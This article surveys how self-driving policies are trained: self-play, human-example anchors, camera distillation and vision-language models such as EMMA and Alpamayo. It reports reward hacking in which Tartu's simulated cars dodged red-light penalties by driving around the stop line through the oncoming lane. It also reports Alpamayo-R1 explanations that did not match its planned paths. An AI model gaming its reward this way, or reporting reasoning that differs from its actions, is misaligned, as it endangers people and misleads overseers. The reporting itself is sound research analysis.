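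| | Tartu, Gigaflow-like network | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| Simulated driving | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

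Gigaflow scored far higher than the Transformer on CARLA, mainly because the Transformer lost points for leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. The two hit other vehicles and pedestrians about equally rarely. Gigaflow had far more practice, a larger network and training on CARLA's own maps, so the results don't show how much each of these contributed.

#### Red lights and stop signs

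The Tartu team watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. The policy was trained in the team's simulator, which penalised a car for touching the line on red. CARLA, where the policy was tested, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully in the junction.

The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. In the simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty for crossing it by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. With the weights the team used for testing, the penalty was 1 point for crossing on red and about 0.25 points a second for driving against the lane. A two-second detour through the oncoming lane would therefore lose a car about half as many points as crossing the line.

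Gigaflow's penalties were similar, yet its policy rarely ran red lights, and the Tartu team could not explain why. They also could not tell whether Gigaflow penalized running stop signs, because the Gigaflow paper mentions such a penalty in one place and only a red-light penalty in another.

The Tartu simulator had no penalty for running stop signs, and its map marked them with the same kind of line as give-way signs, which are much more common in the city. The researchers reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, the junction was empty or no other vehicle was in the way. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to avoid collisions, and stopping at an empty junction does not help with that.

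#### Which rules emerged

The team then staged situations on the map of Tartu to find out which rules the Transformer had learned without a specific reward:

- **Turning from the correct lane:** the car started in the wrong lane and changed before the turn in 127 of 128 tests, though for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before.
- **Avoiding collisions at junctions:** two cars approached on a collision course in 63 tests, and they never collided.
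- **Giving way to the main road:** in those same tests, the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the give-way lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one test.
- **Stopping for pedestrians:** the car stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of tests, passed behind the person in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent.

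The rules that emerged are mostly those that help a driver reach its goal without crashing. A car in the wrong lane may be unable to turn, and two cars that both refuse to give way will collide. But which car goes first doesn't affect the safety of either, as long as they agree. People settle this with signs, and the Tartu cars settled it in some other way that worked among copies of themselves. On a real street, a driver on the main road would expect the car at the give-way line to wait.

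Some of these conventions are hard to put into a reward. The team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly, so it cannot simply penalise failures to give way. It suggests adding reward terms for red lights and pedestrians, and using human examples for behaviour that is hard to define.

People also supply knowledge when they correct a simulator. The first Tartu cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team added a limit on tyre grip. Cars trained with one fixed response to steering and acceleration could make no real progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently. At Apple, as collisions became extremely rare, bugs caused most of the remaining ones. The developers watched videos of crashes, fixed the errors and trained again. Some cars had "left the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. None of this work taught the policy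 a driving manoeuvre, but without it the cars would have spent the extra practice learning from the simulator's errors.

### Supply, experience and result

| System | Supplied | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written nuPlan planner | Map, exact positions and speeds of other road users, car-following formula, scoring rules close to the test's own | None for the driving decisions, though people tuned the settings | Scored 92 on nuPlan, but cannot change lanes and scored 24 in scenes that need negotiation |
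| Gigaflow | Road geometry, exact positions and speeds of nearby road users, stop lines and lights, vehicle dynamics, goals and route distances, nine reward terms including penalties for breaking traffic rules | 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of self-play | Beat specialists on three simulated tests, with 17.5 years between incidents among its own copies, but has not driven a real car |
| Tartu | Map of the city, exact positions of other road users, similar rewards but no stop-sign penalty | 57 or 630 years of self-play | Rarely hit other vehicles on CARLA, but dodged red lights, ignored give-way lines and is not ready for real roads |

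## Adding human examples and camera images to self-play

Self-play taught the simulated cars of Gigaflow and Tartu to avoid copies of themselves, but not what people expect of other drivers or how to find a cyclist in a camera image. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to fill these gaps without returning to large-scale imitation.

### Why a safe driver can seem strange

A policy trained only with copies of itself learns habits that work with those copies but may not work with other drivers. When Sisask and colleagues put their Tartu cars among CARLA's own traffic, some tried to overtake while another car was coming towards them. Both cars braked, and then neither cleared the way. Two of the Tartu cars' 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because a car did not give way at a four-way stop.

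A simple reward can also make a driver hurry. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Like most reinforcement learning, their method discounts later rewards, in this case by 1 per cent for each tenth of a second. The policy finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, while a version guided by human examples took 6.4 seconds. Arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.99^38, or about 0.68, and after 6.4 seconds about 0.53. If a crash gives −1 and prevents arrival, hurrying still earns more reward on average even when it causes a crash on 9 trips out of 100, a risk few people would take to arrive sooner.

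### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues call their remedy "spiced self-play". It works in three steps:

1. They take 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes, from Waymo's public recordings. In each scene they use only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. A small network, called the anchor, learns to predict the driver's next movement.
2. They freeze the anchor, so it no longer changes.
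3. They train a new policy from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and penalise it for departing from the anchor. This takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Training adjusts the policy to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = L_PPO + λ × average of Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

L_PPO is the ordinary self-play objective, named after the proximal policy optimisation algorithm. It falls when the policy makes well-rewarded actions more likely, and it discourages large changes in any one update. In the second term, τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy, respectively, give to action a. The sum over all actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the anchor and policy agree exactly. The weight λ, set at 0.075, controls how much agreement matters compared with reward.

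Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. A policy that waits with probability 0.1 has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, which adds 0.10 to the loss. A policy that waits with probability 0.6 adds only 0.007. The policy can therefore depart from human habits where the reward for doing so is large enough.

The average covers the situations the policy reaches in its own driving, not those in the recordings. The anchor learned only by imitation, so its errors compound, and on its own it completed only 37 per cent of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. But self-play gives the new policy plenty of practice in unfamiliar positions, where the reward still applies even when the anchor's guidance is poor.

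The researchers tested each policy by having it drive one car in 10,000 new scenes while everyone else replayed recorded human movements. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. The imitation model in the comparison is a version of SMART, a leading traffic model. The last two columns show percentages of scenes.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
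|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more made no clear difference. The remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0 per cent with it. Cars trained with human data also kept longer gaps and cut in less often.

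However, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as self-play alone. Thirty minutes of data reduced the combined rate of the two kinds of failure only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. The imitation model also received more than 52 days of data, because it learned from every road user in each scene, which Cornelisse and colleagues put at roughly seven months of driving.

### What replayed drivers cannot test

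A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever the tested car does. It will not brake for a car that pulls out, and it may run into one that has stopped where the original car did not. So the test measures whether a policy fits in with what people did, but not whether it can negotiate with them.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against replayed traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, fewer than the anchored policies did, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among copies of themselves. A policy can therefore do well against recorded traffic partly because it trained among cars that never react to it.

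The team ran a second test on the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most others, with the surrounding cars now following the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula behind the hand-written nuPlan planner. These cars react, though not much like people. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, but three hours reduced them only to 3.6. When the surrounding cars instead replayed recorded human driving in the same scenes, the rates were 4.9 per cent without human data, 2.6 with 30 minutes and 2.8 with three hours. The benefit of human examples is thus less certain when the other cars respond.

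### Scenes matter more than demonstrations

People supplied more than the 30 minutes of driving. Each training scene also came with a road layout and each road user's starting position, speed and destination. The destination was where that person had ended up. The researchers varied the number of scenes separately from the amount of human driving. The table gives the share of the 200 difficult scenes that each policy completed without colliding or leaving the road, with the other drivers replayed from recordings.

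| Training scenes | No human driving | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 1,000 raised the score by 0.56. With 50,000 scenes, adding examples of human driving raised it by only about 0.02. A policy trained on ten layouts seems to learn only those ten, and half an hour of examples cannot make up for the missing layouts. The examples mainly affect how a competent policy behaves around other road users, which explains how they could nearly halve at-fault collisions with 50,000 scenes while barely changing the score.

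Fifty thousand nine-second scenes add up to 125 hours of recorded traffic, so "30 minutes of human data" understates the human data used. But the recordings supplied only where people started and finished, which is much easier to collect than examples of good driving.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving system to a new city by running self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of how people there drive. Wayve, by contrast, adapted its system with recordings of American driving. A map can supply the junctions and lane directions, but local habits, such as how closely people merge, would have to come from another source.

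### Using a large model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already used human data to guide self-play, but with a large imitation model as the anchor, trained on Waymo's full set of 500,000 scenes. The model works somewhat like a language model, but it chooses each road user's next short movement from a fixed list of 200 instead of choosing the next word. The self-play policy used the same list, so Chang and colleagues could compare the policy directly with the model.

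Training adds a term proportional to ln π_ref(a) to the reward for each action, where π_ref(a) is the probability that the model gives the action. An action with a probability of 50 per cent loses 0.69 points before weighting, and one with a probability of 1 per cent loses 4.6. Training also penalises the KL divergence between the policy and the model, Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives the action. Cornelisse and colleagues use the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

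The direction of the divergence matters. If people wait at a junction 80 per cent of the time, a policy that always waits has a divergence of only 0.22 in Chang's version, because it never does anything people rarely do. In Cornelisse's version the divergence would be infinite, because the policy never does something people do 20 per cent of the time. Cornelisse's version therefore pushes the policy harder to cover the full range of human behaviour, while Chang's mainly discourages unusual actions.

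Chang and colleagues trained a policy with only about 65,000 parameters for a billion steps on 10,000 scenes. It scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism test, which compares speeds, gaps and road position with those of recorded drivers. Self-play without the model scored 0.710, and the best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly. Speed matters because the researchers wanted realistic traffic for testing other driving systems.

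Cornelisse and colleagues ran the same kind of test, and 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725. This gain was larger than the one from the big model, but their policies also had 20 times as much practice, and the two set-ups differ in other ways. More human data did not raise the score further. The imitation model scored 0.755 in their test despite crashing more, so resembling human drivers on average does not guarantee safe driving.

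### Teaching a camera what the teacher knows

All these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a car with cameras has to work out from its images. Self-play could use camera images from the start, but a network that interprets images takes a lot of computation to run billions of times. Most projects therefore train two networks. A small "teacher" learns to drive by self-play using exact positions. A larger "student" then receives images of the same situations and learns to do what the teacher would do.

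Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained their teacher for 25 billion steps, using a reward and network modelled on Gigaflow's. The starting points were 335,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuPlan's recordings. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws each scene from the driver's viewpoint in a very simple style, with boxes for vehicles and thin strips for lane markings. Training the student then has two stages:

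1. The student drives every vehicle in the simulator using these drawings. At each step, the software copies the scene, lets the teacher drive the copy for a while, and trains the student to plan the same path. This is DAgger with a network as the expert.
2. The researchers pair real photographs with drawings of the same moments. They freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain the part that interprets images, until a photograph produces nearly the same internal description as its drawing.

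In the drawings, the student needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given level of skill than a network that learned from images by trial and error. Without the second stage's requirement to match internal descriptions, the score on a photorealistic test fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

That test, HUGSIM, rebuilds real streets from photographs so that a car can take paths nobody drove. The best version of Gigapixel's student scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to copy human paths. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that it often yielded to these cars and got stuck, while the imitation-trained network drove fast enough to escape. But the imitation-trained network crashed at higher speeds, averaging 5.3 metres a second against the student's 2.0.

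*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used less recorded data. Its teacher drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres on nuPlan's maps. Software chose the starting positions and destinations, so no recorded driver influenced the teacher. The student used DINOv3, a vision network already trained on general images, and kept the teacher's planning layers unchanged. The only new parts were two small adapters that convert image features into the form those layers take as input.

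The adapters learned from 1.83 million photographs (about 51 hours of video), each paired with a reconstruction of the scene. One training signal was the difference between the teacher's and student's choice of action. The other came from comparing groups of scenes. If the teacher's internal descriptions of two scenes were similar, the student's had to be similar too. Xiong and colleagues compared only the main patterns in these descriptions, because 9 of the 64 dimensions held 80 per cent of the variation in the teacher's descriptions of roads, and 13 held as much for vehicles.

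The student scored 49.0 on 88 HUGSIM scenes, close to the 52.0 scored by its teacher, which had exact positions. The best published rival scored 45.2. These scores are not comparable with Gigapixel's. An older planner, LTF, scored 36.0 in this test and 23.7 in Gigapixel's, partly because Xiong and colleagues used fewer scenes and measured comfort and time to collision differently. Because of gaps in the simulator, the student learned nothing from brake lights or hand signals, and had little practice with pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

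### When the teacher sees too much

A teacher that knows the exact position of everything on the road can react to things that no camera could show. Suppose a cyclist is hidden behind one in ten parked vans. The teacher brakes for that van and drives normally past the other nine. All ten images look the same to the student, so it can copy the teacher best by giving braking a probability of 10 per cent. If it then takes the most likely action, it will pass every van at full speed. A driver that had practised without a teacher, using only the images, would have hit some cyclists in training and might have learned to slow down near all the vans.

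*Pictura* makes this argument for removing the teacher. Its researchers, most of them at the French car-parts maker Valeo, ran self-play directly on simple drawn images for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million kilometres. A small image network and a very fast renderer made this practical. Their policy, Alberti, learned to slow down where its view ended and speed up once it could see that the road was clear. On familiar kinds of map, it drove nearly as well as a version given exact positions, and it drove better than that version on road layouts from Waymo's recordings. But all its images were drawings, and the researchers left real photographs for later.

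### Whether the copies were needed

The carmaker Xiaomi's technical report *DriveZero* (2026) tests whether the other drivers must also learn. Its teacher, DriveRL, controls one car. In half the training worlds the surrounding vehicles replay recordings, and in the other half they follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The worlds start from 922,703 recorded scenes and use points on the human driver's later path as goals. DriveRL gained about 330 years of practice in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

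Averaged over six versions of the nuPlan test, DriveRL scored 93.0. Xiaomi's team then let the policy control up to ten surrounding vehicles as well. The best of four self-play versions scored 93.1 and the others between 92.2 and 92.4, so self-play gave no consistent advantage. The runs were not perfectly matched, because the self-play versions had a quarter as many simulated worlds and twice as many training updates. The nuPlan test also uses the same scripted traffic that the single car had trained against, which may hide any benefit of learning to deal with more natural drivers.

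Rowe and colleagues did find a benefit when training the student. On HUGSIM, a student that never drove during training scored 18.6. One that drove a single car and received the teacher's corrections scored 30.1, and one that drove every car scored 33.2. Most of the gain came from letting the student make its own mistakes. The smaller gain from driving every car may come from richer traffic or from more training data, since every vehicle in a scene then produces examples.

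DriveZero's camera-based student learned from the teacher's planned paths on recorded scenes and never drove in a simulator. With extra simulated images, it scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a test of four-second plans, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. This is weak evidence of better driving. The human scored a perfect 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the student scored 99.2 and 99.4. The student's overall score was higher because the test also gives credit for progress.

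Replacing human paths with the teacher's paths did not help by itself. A small version of the student scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the researchers also had the teacher generate paths to other destinations from the same starting point. The teacher can demonstrate both a left turn and a right turn from the same position, whereas a recording shows only the one the driver chose.

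Xiaomi's team also found that a system can score well on a benchmark without following a traffic rule. In a separate experiment, they added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but the nuPlan score also fell in all six versions, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because it does not count red-light violations.

### Driving on real roads

Xiaomi has put DriveRL, the teacher, on a small fleet of cars. The onboard software detects other road users and builds a local map for the policy, so the camera student is not involved. The company trained this version on its own driving logs with self-play, expecting the more natural traffic to matter on real streets even though it made no difference on nuPlan. It also included faulty detections from real cars in the training so that the policy would not depend on perfect information. The evidence is a demonstration on one crowded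 city road, with no figures for distance, takeovers or crashes.

The Tartu team also matched its simulator to the limits of its real car. The car's detection software cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, so the simulated policy does not receive that information either and has to judge from size and speed.

According to *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* by PlusAI, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, its system is grounded in more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. Self-play then creates difficult traffic for the system to practise in, for instance by having 60 per cent of the simulated drivers attempt a lane change at once. A separate safety program checks the planned paths before the truck follows one. The company doesn't report how much the self-play traffic improved its trucks, so we can't tell from its account how much each source contributes.

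### Supply, experience and result

| System | Supplied | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes of human driving, up to 50,000 scenes with starting positions and destinations, exact positions, simple reward | About 63 years of self-play | At-fault collisions in 0.7% of scenes with replayed drivers, against 2.1% without human driving |
| SPACeR | Imitation model trained on 500,000 scenes, 10,000 training scenes, exact positions | 1 billion steps of self-play | More realistic traffic than plain self-play, about ten times faster than the imitation models |
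| Gigapixel | 335,000 recorded scenes, Gigaflow-style rewards, photographs paired with drawings | 25 billion steps for the teacher, 150 million for the student | 38.5 on HUGSIM from camera images, against 35.7 for the same network trained on human paths |
| TerraTransfer | Maps, Gigaflow-style rewards, pretrained vision network, 51 hours of paired images | 2.4 billion km of self-play for the teacher | 49.0 on a different set of HUGSIM scenes, close to its teacher's 52.0 |
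| DriveZero | 922,703 recorded scenes, scripted traffic, rewards, vision network built from four pretrained ones | About 330 years for the teacher, which drove one car among scripted traffic | 95.3 on NAVSIM from camera images, with a self-play version of the teacher demonstrated on real roads |

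## Driving models pretrained on internet data

TerraTransfer's student began with a vision network already trained on general images. Other developers now start with a more extensively trained network, a vision-language model, which has learned from huge collections of internet text and images to answer questions about pictures. They then teach it to drive. They hope the internet data will help most with rare events, which a fleet may hardly ever record but people have often photographed and described.

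### From answering questions to planning a path

Waymo's researchers tried this with Gemini, Google's family of general models. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, describe a system that puts everything except the camera images into words. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives pictures from cameras all around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions, written out as numbers.
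2. It writes a short rationale, which covers the road and weather, the objects that matter and their coordinates, what those objects are doing, and a decision such as "Keep speed, then brake."
3. It writes a path for the next five seconds as 25 pairs of coordinates in metres.
4. Other software turns the path into steering and braking.

The paths need no labelling, because the model learns to match where the human driver went. Software also produces the rationales used in training. Existing detection programs find the objects, Gemini describes them, and a simple rule derives the decision from the recorded speeds. Writing coordinates as plain text lets the model reuse what it learned in pretraining. In drawing the lanes ahead, adding brackets, commas and other punctuation improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent.

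NVIDIA's Alpamayo models express their reasoning in words, but not their paths. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. The model first learned to plan from recorded driving, drawn from a collection of 80,000 hours in 25 countries. It then learned to explain its decisions from 700,000 short clips with written explanations. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good explanations, paths that matched them, and safe driving.

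Someone who has watched a whole clip can easily explain the driver's decision by a cause that was not yet visible when the driver acted. NVIDIA's annotators therefore listed possible causes from the two seconds before the decision, and only then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations, and general models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Alpamayo therefore gets pretrained knowledge from both the model it starts from and the explanations it is trained on.

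A smaller network then produces the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and how tightly it turns. Simple equations of motion convert these into positions, so the path cannot have the car sliding sideways.

This network learns to turn random noise into a path, a method called flow matching. In training, software mixes each recorded value a with a random value ε:

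x = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded value). The network receives x and t and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded value. Suppose the driver braked at −2 metres per second squared and the noise was 0.6. The direction is −2.6, so ten steps of −0.26 lead from 0.6 to −2. Different noise can lead to different driving paths, which is useful at a fork. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which shares its title with Wayve's 2018 paper, explains that a network trained to give one best guess averages the left and right branches and steers between them.

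The largest of these models are too large to run in a car. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says the model's main part is three times the size of earlier Alpamayo models. NVIDIA intends it partly as a teacher for smaller models. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit, says the company will shrink it to about 2 billion parameters through distillation and by storing its numbers less precisely. In the car, other software will choose between the smaller model's path and one from a conventional driving program.

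Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model of about that size, followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model is built from a small pretrained one and writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it. Reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator raised its driving performance by 48.9 per cent compared with the best version without it.

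### With and without the pretrained start

To measure what pretraining contributes, researchers have to train the same driving model with and without it. Hwang and colleagues did this on nuScenes, a public open-loop test with only about six hours of training data. The table gives the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's.

| Starting point | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average |
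|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gemini | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Gemini, then Waymo's own driving data | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Small network that receives no images | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Starting from Gemini cut the average error by 5 centimetres, or about 14 per cent. Another 203,117 hours of Waymo's recordings cut it by 3 centimetres more. But the network in the last row, which used only the car's own motion, did slightly better than EMMA with a random start. This test is therefore a poor measure of what pretraining teaches about roads, because a system can do well on it without looking at the road.

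Six hours is also so little data that any useful prior should help. The comparison lacks a model that started from random weights and trained on all 203,117 hours, which would show whether Gemini's advantage survives when driving data are plentiful. A second Waymo test hints that the advantage would shrink but not disappear. It compared a version of EMMA built on Gemini with one built on PaLI, another Google model. The Gemini version's error five seconds ahead was 0.12 metres lower without the extra recordings (0.68 against 0.80) and 0.07 metres lower with them (0.61 against 0.68).

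Experiments with robot arms also show that pretraining helps. *VLM4VLA* (2026) found that models trained from scratch did substantially worse on both of its benchmarks, at every model size. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found the same on several other benchmarks, and stronger pretrained models generally led to better robot performance. These tests are closed-loop, unlike nuScenes, but robots have far less recorded data than cars, so pretraining may help them more.

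Training can also damage what a model has already learned. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting a vision-language model for robot tasks through a small number of added parameters gave a more reliable starting point than retraining the whole model. But *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) reports that leaving the model completely unchanged limited performance on NAVSIM, the test of four-second driving plans, as did skipping an extra round of pretraining on driving.

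KE:SAI is the strongest evidence against the approach. Its policy has 68 million parameters, uses one front camera and contains no vision-language model. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day on eight graphics processors. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, it beat Alpamayo 1 (the released version of Alpamayo-R1) and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of driving data and, judging by NVIDIA's size comparison, has roughly 150 times as many parameters.

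The comparison was uncontrolled because the two systems differ in design, data and training method, and KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. It still shows that a system trained without internet text can beat a pretrained one if its training method is good. The evidence conflicts mainly on closed-loop driving. The matched experiments favour pretraining, but the only one on cars is open-loop, and none tests rare road events separately, though they are the main reason for using pretraining.

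Alpamayo-R1 reported ordinary and difficult scenes separately, but it compared two pretrained models, only one of which learned from written explanations, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of pretraining. The explanations reduced prediction error by 5 per cent in ordinary scenes and 13 per cent in difficult ones. In 75 difficult closed-loop scenes, the car left the road in 11 per cent with explanations and 17 per cent without. The average distance between events that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.87 kilometres with explanations and 0.86 without.

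### Learning from other people's dashcams

Drivers upload large amounts of dashcam video from roads all over the world, but it comes without steering data, maps or labels. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) describes how Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company, trained a student network on about two million such clips, using three existing networks as teachers. One teacher estimates the three-dimensional shape of the scene, one labels things such as road, vehicles and pedestrians, and one picks out what is moving. The teachers receive the whole clip, but the student receives only the first few frames, so it must learn to predict what will happen next.

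The researchers then trained the student to plan paths for NAVSIM. With a tenth of the labelled examples it scored 81.4, about the same as other pretrained networks trained on all of them. With every example it scored 85.2, higher than some systems that use several cameras and lidar. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driving model built on a vision-language model, which also uses one front camera, scored 86.4 after training by imitation alone. For this kind of test, pretraining on road video may therefore help nearly as much as pretraining on general text and images, though the student also learned from teacher models that had their own training.

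GENCI's *Autonomous Driving from Internet Videos via Generative Models* (2025) describes a driving system trained without teachers. Researchers at Sorbonne University and valeo.ai, the research arm of the car-parts maker Valeo, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter network to predict what comes next in about 1,800 hours of online dashcam video. A second network used the first one's internal representations to plan paths. Larger models and more video improved both the predictions and the driving, and the system performed competitively in simulated near-crashes, particularly head-on ones.

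A model can learn to predict what happens in a video without learning why, because the causes aren't labelled. If cars always slow down at a particular junction, a network can predict that they will without learning that a sign requires it. GENCI, which provides supercomputers to French researchers, is therefore partly right to argue that a model able to continue a video accurately must have learned the rules behind it, including how people behave.

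### Generating scenes the fleet never recorded

Pretraining can also improve the simulator in which a car practises. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model for generating interactive scenes. Waymo says most companies train such simulators only on their own road recordings. Genie 3 was pretrained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's simulator can generate a tornado, an elephant in the road or a street full of floating furniture.

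Internet video has no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce the lidar readings its cars would receive along with the camera images. Engineers can control a scene by steering the car differently from the original driver, rearranging the road and the other road users, or typing a request for snow or darkness. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would pick up in the same scene.

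Older simulators rebuild a scene from recorded images, and the picture breaks down when the simulated car goes too far from the recorded route. The Waymo World Model fills in what the cameras missed, so it can be used to test whether the car could have gone first instead of giving way. But what it fills in may be wrong. For example, Waymo has no recordings of elephants to compare with a simulated one, so it cannot easily check whether the animal's movement and lidar returns are realistic.

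That matters little if engineers only want to know whether the car keeps clear of a large animal, but much more if they want to estimate how often it would crash. Waymo published demonstrations, but no measurement of how much the simulator improved its cars. One demonstration shows a flooded street, yet in the same year the company recalled cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads. NVIDIA (2026) announced a similar generator, OmniDreams, which lets developers simulate rare driving scenes in large numbers.

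### An officer at a crash

Suppose a crash blocks a lane at a junction. The light is red, but a police officer is waving cars onto the wrong side of the road to get past the wreck. A car must recognise that the person is directing traffic, that the officer's signal overrides the light, and that the wave means "go" and is meant for this car. It must then find the gap and steer through it. A teenager has learned most of this before their first driving lesson. The table gives the likely source of each piece of knowledge for driving models.

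| Knowledge | Waymo's cars | EMMA and Alpamayo | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is directing traffic | Vision-language model | Pretraining | None |
| The officer overrides the light | Vision-language model | Pretraining, perhaps written explanations | None |
| The wave means "go" | Vision-language model, recorded driving | Pretraining, recorded driving | None |
| Where the gap is | Lidar, radar and cameras | Cameras | Exact positions from the simulator |
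| How to steer through it | Recorded driving and simulation | Recorded driving | Self-play |

Gigaflow's policy would process the officer as another road user and would most likely wait at the light. Networks pretrained on dashcam video may have learned that cars curve around wrecks. But Applied Intuition's teacher models label shapes, categories and movement, so the student model would have to learn the officer's authority from later examples of driving.

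There is some evidence that vision-language models have the missing knowledge. In the 2025 talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vanhoucke showed one a picture of an overturned car on tram tracks. Its answer included the advice to "pay close attention to the emergency personnel and any instructions they may give". That covers the officer's authority, but the model did not have to interpret a gesture or plan a path. In Waymo's car, the program that checks each path would also need an exception to its red-light rule.

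Hwang and colleagues give a closer example, in which a traffic controller signalled EMMA's car to proceed and EMMA planned a path through the junction. One scene cannot show that EMMA planned this path because of the gesture, since it could have planned the same path from the car's own motion or from other traffic. A better test would use two copies of the scene that differ only in the controller's hand, one waving the car on and one raised to stop it. The Waymo World Model might be able to generate such a pair if it draws hands accurately enough.

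### Explanations that don't match the driving

A driving model's written explanation can misdescribe the road or fail to match the path the model plans. Before its reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 described one scene as straightforward driving behind a red car, although construction barriers stood in the way. In another scene, it wrote that the car would stop at a sign and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never moved on.

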